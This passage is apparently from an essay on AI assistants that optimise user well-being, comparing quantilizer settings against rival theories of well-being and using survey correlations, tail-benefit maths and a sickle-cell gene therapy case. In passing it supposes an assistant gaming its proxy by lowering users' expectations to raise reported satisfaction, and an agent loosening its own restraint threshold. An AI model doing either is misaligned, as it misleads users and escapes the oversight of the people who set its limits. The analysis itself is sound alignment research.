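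Baumeister and colleagues then looked for things that went with happiness but not meaning, or the reverse. Feeling good more often correlated strongly with happiness among people who found their lives equally meaningful (0.65), but had almost no correlation with meaning among equally happy people (0.06). Worry, stress and thinking about the past or future all went with more meaning but less happiness. So did giving to other people, while happiness went more with taking from them. If these patterns are causal, an assistant that optimized predicted happiness might make users' lives less meaningful by steering them away from caring for others. The researchers call their results tentative because they tested many correlations, some of which could have arisen by chance.

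### What the surveys measure

Survey questions match the three theories only roughly. Reports of positive emotion are a fair guide to hedonism, at least if people remember their feelings accurately. Life satisfaction is harder to classify. Some philosophers treat it as the basis of a fourth theory, on which well-being is judging that your life is going well overall. Plant argues in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* (2026) that this is really a desire theory, because people can judge their lives as a whole only by comparing them with how they want them to go. On this account, their satisfaction depends on how far their global desires, those about life as a whole, have been fulfilled. If someone had two equally important global desires, to run a marathon and to fall in love, their life satisfaction would be the average of how far they had fulfilled each one.

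One of Plant's examples is a painter who is poor and miserable but thinks life as an accountant would be worse. A hedonist would recommend accountancy if it would make the painter happier. A life satisfaction survey might favour painting, as would a theory that counts the painter's global desires.

The philosopher Daniel Haybron objects that satisfying a desire means actually getting what you want, while life satisfaction only requires thinking you are. Plant replies that both theories come in versions that require the world to match the person's beliefs and versions that don't. This seems a good reply about the theories, but surveys can record only what people think. A user who wants sincere company and wrongly believes they have it may report being very satisfied. Surveys can make hedonism and desire theories look closer than they are when people are happily deceived.

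Plant thinks the life satisfaction theory is false, partly because it implies that you could have the best possible life just by deciding that your life was going perfectly. The survey measure has a similar weakness. An assistant trained to raise users' life satisfaction could do so by persuading them to expect less.

None of the questions measures well-being as an objective-list theory defines it, since even a rating of meaning is the person's own opinion. Baumeister and colleagues let each respondent decide what "meaningful" meant. The British Psychological Society mentions this as a limitation, along with the North American sample. Baumeister and colleagues include terrorists among the people whose lives could be very meaningful without being happy, but few list theorists would take a terrorist's high rating as evidence of a good life.

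### Are the correlations high enough?

We can compare these results with the correlations that guarantee an improvement, although none of the researchers was studying AI training. Those correlations are 0.60 if an assistant selects the top half of ordinary options and 0.81 if it selects the top tenth. The figures for happiness and meaning fall between these thresholds, but they come from comparing different people, while the guarantee concerns the options that the assistant chooses among.

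Pleasure and meaning can be strongly correlated across people even when they conflict within each person's life. Suppose that one of Ann's two usual evenings scores 8 for pleasure and 9 for meaning, and the other scores 9 for pleasure and 8 for meaning. One of Ben's scores 2 for pleasure and 3 for meaning, and the other scores 3 for pleasure and 2 for meaning. Across all four evenings, the correlation between pleasure and meaning is 0.95. Yet an assistant that chose each person's more pleasant evening would always choose the less meaningful one.

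The survey by Benjamin and colleagues is a better match because each answer compares two options for the same person. They report the share of the variation in choice that the happiness or satisfaction answers explain, and the square root of that share is the correlation. The table compares this correlation with the thresholds.

| Measure compared with choice | Sample | Correlation | At least 0.60? | At least 0.81? |
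|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Denver, six decisions | 0.81 | Yes | Borderline |
| Happiness in a typical week | Denver, six decisions | 0.74 | Yes | No |
| Happiness just after choosing | Cornell, ten decisions | 0.61 | Yes | No |
| Happiness, apple or orange | Cornell | 0.75 | Yes | No |
| Happiness, passion or practical career | Cornell | 0.49 | No | No |

For the career decision, even selecting the top half of options by predicted happiness is not guaranteed to give people more of what they would choose. The lack of a guarantee does not mean that selection will do harm. At the correlation of 0.74, selecting the top tenth would reduce the strength of people's preference by 0.33 standard deviations in the worst case, but increase it by 1.30 if the relationship were linear.

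Benjamin and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with trade-offs, so the correlation across all of people's decisions is probably higher than the correlations they measured. But 20% of the students said they had tried to make their two answers consistent, which would inflate the measured correlations.

Measurement error also affects correlations. Random errors in either measure make the correlation look weaker than it is. If a measure's reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing, then

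observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second).

In the survey by Baumeister and colleagues, the correlation between answers a month apart was 0.82 for happiness and 0.76 for meaning. If we use these as the reliabilities, correcting for measurement error raises the correlations between happiness and meaning from 0.63 and 0.70 to about 0.80 and 0.89. This correction is probably too large, because some people's lives changed during the month. Within each survey, people answered the three happiness questions very consistently, and did the same for the three meaning questions. If we estimate reliability from this consistency instead, the corrected correlations are at most about 0.67 and 0.74. Errors that affect both measures can also make a correlation look too strong. For example, someone in a good mood may give higher ratings for everything.

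Correcting for errors in both measures makes sense for a philosopher who wants to know how closely happiness and meaning are related. But if an assistant ranks options by measured happiness, all the errors in that measure will affect its choices. Its designer should therefore correct only for errors in the measure of meaning. With the monthly figures, this gives correlations of about 0.72 and 0.80, both still below 0.81.

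Error does not explain all of the difference between choice and happiness either. Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 230 of the students twice, which let them estimate the errors. After they corrected for these, predicted happiness was an even better predictor of choice, but sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status still helped predict choices.

### Many small choices and a few large ones

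Someone who favours mild optimization can reply that the surveys make the theories seem to disagree more in ordinary life than they do. In the students' answers, predicted happiness explained 38% of the variation in choice, and adding 11 other considerations, including health, social life and sense of purpose, raised this only to 41%. Benjamin and colleagues also suggest that most decisions in life may be minor ones, like choosing between an apple and an orange. For that choice, 37% of students expected no difference in happiness, and the rest nearly always chose the fruit they expected to make them happier.

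This is a good reply for an assistant that helps with snacks and television, but a weaker one for an assistant that also gives advice about careers and families, because a few decisions can account for most of what is at stake. Suppose a user asks for advice on 1,000 decisions, 990 of them like the choice of fruit and 10 like the choice of career. At the rates in the student survey, choice and predicted happiness will conflict in about 50 of the minor decisions and four of the major ones. If each career decision matters a thousand times as much to the user as a piece of fruit, the four major conflicts account for nearly 99% of what is at stake across all the conflicts.

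Most students said they would "definitely" or "probably" choose one of the options, and their answers about happiness were often similarly firm, so the disagreements don't seem to come mostly from people who hardly cared which option they got. Asking about only one version of a decision also misses some of the disagreement. Some of the Denver patients chose between a high income and leaving a legacy three times, with a different income each time. Among those who consistently found the income option more attractive as the amount rose, choice and predicted happiness conflicted about 12% of the time at a given income, but 22% of these patients had a conflict for at least one income. An assistant that suggested slightly different jobs to the same user could therefore turn a choice on which the theories agreed into one on which they disagreed.

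### Why imitation takes sides

An assistant that imitates people perfectly will reproduce whatever contested choices they make. This is not neutral between the theories, even though the designer has not told the assistant which one to follow, because people often don't choose what would make them happiest or what an objective list would recommend.

In the career question, for example, about 56% of the students who expected to be happier following their passion would still choose the practical career. An assistant that imitated these students would recommend the practical career to a similar student about 56% of the time. A hedonist who trusted the students' predictions would recommend the passion every time, while a simple desire theorist would recommend the practical career to each student who preferred it.

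Selection can then push the advice strongly in either direction. If a quantilizer ranks the two options by predicted happiness, setting q = 0.5 raises the chance that it recommends the passion from 44% to 87%, and at q = 0.43 or below it always does. If it ranks them by what similar students would most often choose, then at q = 0.5 it always recommends the practical career. The two assistants give nearly opposite advice at q = 0.5, even though they start from the same base distribution and neither option becomes more than twice as likely as before.

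A quantilizer's limit of 1/q gives less protection when contested options are common, just as it does when errors in a proxy are common. Restricting the assistant to common behaviour does not solve this, because following a passion and taking a practical career are both common.

An assistant that copies the user's own choices exactly seems to do no harm, since it recommends what the user would have done anyway, but it also gives no useful advice. Most base distributions come from other people's choices, so an imitator may tell a student who would have followed a passion that most similar students chose the practical career. Who counts as similar can therefore determine which theory the advice favours.

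People's preferences partly reflect what they already have. In the British sample, Adler and colleagues found that people with three or more children were 10 percentage points less likely than people without children to choose the life that was happier, more satisfied or more worthwhile. People who care less about happiness may be more likely to have children, or having children may change what they want. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of 4,000 people, found that happier people more often chose happy lives over healthy ones, while healthier people more often chose healthy lives. An assistant that imitated people in similar circumstances would therefore tend to recommend more of what the user already had. It would tell a healthy but unhappy user to value health, even if that user had most to gain from becoming happier.

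## How much benefit does restraint give up?

An unhappy user who gets only ordinary advice misses the extra benefit of better advice. This loss is small if the best options are only slightly better than the good ones, and large if they are many times better.

### How much better the best options are

Plant and animal breeders face a similar question when they decide what fraction of a population to breed from. *Short-Term Selection Response* (Walsh, 2020) gives a formula for the average of the top fraction q when a trait is normally distributed. The average, in standard deviations above the mean, is the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff for that fraction, divided by q. For the top tenth, the cutoff is 1.28 and the height is 0.1755, so the average is 1.755. For the top hundredth, the average is 2.665, so being ten times as selective adds only 0.91 standard deviations.

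The result is very different under a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, in which a benefit exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. A tenth of options then exceed √10, or about 3.2, and a hundredth exceed 10. The average above any threshold t is 2t, because the share of benefits above t that also exceed x is t²/x², and adding up these shares for all x above t gives an average excess of t. So the top tenth averages 6.3 and the top hundredth averages 20. Each time the assistant becomes ten times as selective, the average grows by a factor of √10. *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions* (2018) collects formulas for tail averages like these.

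| Options selected | Normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Pareto with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 2 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| Top tenth | 1.76 | 6.3 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 20 |
| Top thousandth | 3.37 | 63 |

An assistant that stops at the top tenth gets about half the improvement it would get from the top thousandth if benefits are normally distributed, but only 7% if they follow this Pareto distribution.

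It is hard to know which case is closer to real life. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay about how good the future could be, argues that the value of experiences is probably heavy-tailed. It cites a survey in which more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Even if intensity followed a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, only a quarter of people should report such a gap. For more than half to report it, the exponent would have to be below 1, which makes the average infinite. I'd be surprised if experiences were that unequal, so people were probably using the numbers loosely.

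Forethought also points out that someone unsure whether the tail is heavy should still expect a heavy one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that benefits are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a 10% chance that they follow the Pareto distribution above. The Pareto possibility accounts for 16% of the expected benefit of the top tenth, but 57% of the expected benefit of the top thousandth.

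All these figures assume that the assistant can see the true benefit of each option. If it relies instead on a proxy that is linearly related to well-being, with a correlation of 0.5, moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth of options adds 0.46 standard deviations of well-being instead of 0.91. Staying at the top tenth and raising the correlation to 0.76 would add as much. With an imperfect proxy, restraint therefore gives up less than the figures suggest. Even mild selection may gain little in practice, since quantilizers clearly beat imitation in only one of Carey's three games.

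### A rare treatment that all three theories favour

Some of the largest benefits come from removing one serious problem from a life that is otherwise going well. Forethought suggests that value may be a product of several factors, so the life of someone with good health, money and relationships but severe depression could be closer in value to the median life than to the best ones. If there are five factors, each between 0 and 1, and someone scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth, the product is about 0.07. Raising the worst factor to 0.9 increases the product to about 0.59, while raising one of the others to 1 leaves it at about 0.07.

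Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories all count relief from severe depression or pain as a large benefit. It reduces suffering, the person nearly always wants it, and it makes friendship and achievement easier. Such benefits can be rare even though all three kinds of theory agree on them.

One example is exa-cel, a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood stem cells. In this inherited disorder, misshapen red blood cells block blood vessels and cause crises of severe pain. *Emerging Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease* reports that 29 of 30 patients went at least 12 months without a severe crisis, and that quality of life improved. *Clinical data comparison for FDA-approved gene therapies in sickle cell disease* reports that 37 of 43 patients had no crises during follow-up, which ranged from under a month to almost four years. Patients first need chemotherapy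 with busulfan, and *Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies* describes the side effects as those doctors expect from the chemotherapy and transplant. The trial enrolled only people aged 12 to 35 and excluded those with advanced organ damage. For patients like those in the trial, though, it is hard to think of a plausible theory of well-being on which years of severe pain would be better than treatment.

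Suppose that one such patient in 1,000 currently chooses the treatment, and that an assistant advises 1,000 such patients. If it suggests exa-cel to all of them, if they all accept, and if the trial results carry over, about 967 will go at least a year without a severe crisis. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can suggest it to only about ten. With that restraint, more than 950 people could miss out on a year without a severe crisis.

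The designer can avoid much of this loss by using specialists' recommendations as the base distribution. If specialists would recommend exa-cel to these patients 40% of the time, a quantilizer that ranks it first and uses a q of 0.4 or lower will always suggest it. This doesn't help with a treatment so new that nobody recommends it yet, because a quantilizer never suggests anything with a base probability of zero.

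A limit on changes to the patient's life would allow the cure if the limit were based on other people's lives instead of the patient's past. It would still rule out a treatment that spared someone the headaches and low moods most people have.

Engineered bliss is also rare, but the theories disagree about its value. Suppose that the cure scores 50 on every theory, while engineered bliss scores 50 for pleasure and −50 on the objective list, and that each has a base probability of one in 1,000. A 0.1-quantilizer suggests each of them with a probability of at most one in 100. This limits the expected loss from bliss on the objective list to 0.5, but it also limits the expected gain from the cure to 0.5 on every theory. Ranking the two by their worst score on any theory would put the cure first and bliss last, but the quantilizer would still suggest the cure with a probability of at most one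 in 100.

MIRI acknowledges that agents that avoid extreme strategies lose benefits as well as avoiding risks. It mentions a possible remedy, Taylor's "targeted-impact" quantilization, which keeps a system's impact low only within a chosen domain. A medical assistant could search widely among treatments for pain while staying close to ordinary practice in anything that changes what patients want or whom they spend time with. The designer would have to know beforehand where the theories disagree, which is easier for friendship than for a drug that relieves pain but also dulls curiosity.

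### What each theory would count as lost

In the evening example, q = 0.4 was the most selective setting that all three theories favoured over milder ones. The table compares it with imitation and with each theory's best option.

| Theory | Imitation | q = 0.4 | Best option | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.26 | 0.65 | 3.00 (companion) | 14% |
| Desire theory | 0.21 | 0.54 | 1.20 (choir) | 33% |
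| Objective list | 0.12 | 0.30 | 1.00 (choir) | 20% |

The last column shows the improvement over imitation as a share of the largest improvement possible on that theory. We can compare these shares across theories without a common scale because changing a theory's units doesn't affect them. On all three theories, the quantilizer gives up at least two thirds of the possible improvement.

The three theories differ on what the user is missing. A hedonist counts the missed evenings with the companion as a loss, while desire and list theorists count avoiding those evenings as a benefit and missing the choir as the loss. If its scores are accurate, the worst-score rule recovers all of the possible gain as desire and list theorists measure it, but only 45% as a hedonist does.

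For larger changes, a hedonist would probably count engineered bliss as the greatest loss, especially if the value of experiences is heavy-tailed. A list theorist might care more about discoveries or works of art that come only from very unusual lives, such as the life of a mathematician who spends seven years on one theorem.

On a desire theory, the loss depends on what people want, and people may stop wanting things they can't have. Forethought raises the possibility that future people will engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. On a simple desire theory, they would then lose almost nothing, however much pleasure or knowledge they were missing. The loss could still be large on a version that counts what people would want if they were informed. The two versions differ in the same way about a patient who has never heard of a treatment and has given up hoping for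 one.

### The reversal test

A preference for ordinary lives might just be a preference for what we are used to. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) call an inappropriate preference of this kind status quo bias. One of their examples is a survey of California electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with cheaper, less reliable service, who chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60% preferred to keep it and only 6% preferred the other group's service. Of those with less reliable service, 58% preferred to keep it and only 6% preferred the reliable service.

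The reversal test applies to anything that can go up or down. If someone thinks increasing it would be bad, the test is whether they think decreasing it would be good. If they think both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one nearby, since most levels are not. Without an explanation, we should suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, but we can ask the same question about ordinary suffering. Hardly anyone would want to increase it by a tenth, so someone who objects to an assistant that would reduce it by a tenth has to explain why people now suffer the right amount. The history of medicine makes this difficult. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about thirty years over the twentieth century, and a system built in 1900 to keep lives ordinary would have treated much earlier deaths as normal.

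The objector could say that any change has transition costs. Bostrom and Ord agree that these sometimes justify keeping things as they are. For example, making everyone four inches taller would mean redesigning clothes and buildings for no obvious benefit. But they note that these costs usually come only once, while the benefits can be permanent.

They have a second version of the test that takes such costs into account. In an adaptation to suffering, a pollutant makes everyone slightly more prone to despair, and doctors offset it with a safe, permanent treatment. Years later the pollutant disappears, leaving people less prone to despair than they were originally. If we shouldn't put it back, the treatment would presumably have been good even without the pollutant.

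Another reply is that pain evolved to warn people about injuries. This is a good reason not to abolish pain, but a weak reason to think its present level is best for us. Evolution favours reproduction, not happiness, and some kinds of pain, such as migraines, don't seem to warn of much.

An objective list theorist has a better explanation for some kinds of suffering. If part of loving someone is grieving when they die, both less grief and more grief could be worse than the present amount. This explanation passes the test for grief, though not for toothache.

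According to the reply from risk, it can be sensible to leave things alone if reducing suffering might bring either a small gain or a very large loss. Bostrom and Ord answer that a change might also bring unexpected benefits, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. The reply from risk is stronger when a change is irreversible, because we can't try it and then undo it if it goes badly.

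The reversal test is about whether a change would have good consequences, not whether the person affected consented to it. Bostrom and Ord leave open whether moral rules might forbid a change with good consequences. Someone whose assistant gradually alters their temperament has not consented to that change, even if they end up happier, whereas a patient who agrees to exa-cel has consented to less pain.

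The test is also weaker for very large changes because, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote, a local optimum is less surprising in a wide range of levels than in a narrow one. The test therefore supports modest reductions in suffering more strongly than a life of engineered bliss. Some hedonists still think status quo bias explains part of our reluctance to enter the experience machine, since people who are told they are already in one are more likely to want to stay.

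### If the best futures are a narrow target

Forethought's essay makes a more ambitious argument against staying near the present. It calls a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve, and argues that few futures qualify unless people aim for the best. Even a peaceful, rich society in which everyone is happy and free could fall far short of that threshold.

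A civilization able to design new kinds of beings could act on the wrong theory of well-being. It might fill the future with blissful machines, which would lose almost everything of value if an objective list theory is right. Filling the future with people who make friends and discoveries could waste most of the available resources if only experience matters.

If this is right, a society that stayed near the present would give up nearly all the value it could have had. But a society that optimized hard for the wrong theory could do the same. Suppose that three theories are equally likely, and that each assigns a value of 1 to a future designed for it, 0 to a future designed for either of the others, and 0.01 to a future like the present. Devoting all resources to one theory has an expected value of a third, compared with 0.01 for staying near the present. Dividing resources equally among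 the three also yields a third, whichever theory is true, if value is proportional to resources. On these assumptions, compromise is a much better response to disagreement than restraint.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A bad enough future could have negative value on the other theories, and setting each theory's best future at 1 is a choice of scale. Forethought shows that different ways of comparing moral views can reverse the ranking of a cautious plan and an ambitious one.

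Forethought's conclusion also depends on measuring value by comparing gambles. On this measure, one future is more than twice as good as a second if a 50% chance of the first, with extinction otherwise, is preferable to a guarantee of the second. Forethought accepts that its view therefore favours a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. Anyone who would refuse that gamble has reason to doubt that near-best futures are such a narrow target, and so to think that staying near a good present gives up less benefit.

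A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for one that could. A society could likewise be cautious for a while and aim for something much better later. According to a *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself to a near-best future. Mild optimization would suit such a period well, provided that it was temporary.

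### When to relax the restraint

Waiting is most valuable when a choice is permanent and waiting would show whether it is a mistake. Suppose an irreversible bliss treatment makes a life better by 10 points a year if hedonism is true and worse by 10 if it is false. The person has ten years left, and one year of research would settle whether hedonism is true. Someone who is 90% sure of hedonism expects 80 points from starting now and 81 from waiting, because after waiting they could refuse the treatment if hedonism turned out to be false. If they could instead stop the treatment after a year, starting now would be worth 89.

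This defence is weaker if the research doesn't settle anything. We can expect to learn whether exa-cel keeps working, or whether people with chatbot companions lose touch with their friends. But philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether pleasure is the only good, and another year probably won't help much. Delay is also irreversible for the people who have to wait, because a patient who spends five more years in pain doesn't get those years back when the restraint ends.

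A designer can at least use evidence about ordinary choices to judge when it is safe to lower q. If n independent choices from the base distribution include no serious harm, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate of serious harm in that distribution is below about 3/n. A quantilizer's rate is then at most about 3/(nq). To keep this bound to one in 100, q must be at least about 300/n.

- With 300 checked choices, the assistant can only imitate.
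- With 3,000, q can be 0.1.
- With 30,000, q can be 0.01.

This calculation uses only ordinary choices, so it doesn't predict an assistant's behaviour at a stronger setting from its good behaviour at a milder one. But the checks have to cover every theory the designer takes seriously, and they will miss harms that take years to appear. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* leaves open when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns. It seems safer for people to adjust the threshold, at least at first, because an agent that judged its own evidence could loosen its restraint by mistake.

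The designer can also vary q with the stakes, by dividing the expected harm of ordinary choices by the highest expected harm they will accept. In the evening example, ordinary choices have an expected harm of 0.04 on the objective list, so if the designer will accept 0.1, q can be 0.4. For careers or marriages, ordinary choices may do so much harm that the rule allows no selection.

High stakes alone are a poor reason for restraint, however, because the most valuable advice also concerns high-stakes decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), a paper on making decisions from uncertain predictions, recommends more conservative medical treatment when the possible outcomes vary widely. It also notes that a system that avoids all risk by never acting is useless. For well-being, disagreement between theories adds uncertainty, so the designer could choose a low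 q when the theories agree and the medical evidence is good, and a higher q when the theories conflict. The assistant could then recommend exa-cel to nearly every suitable patient and stay cautious about a drug that is supposed to cause permanent bliss.
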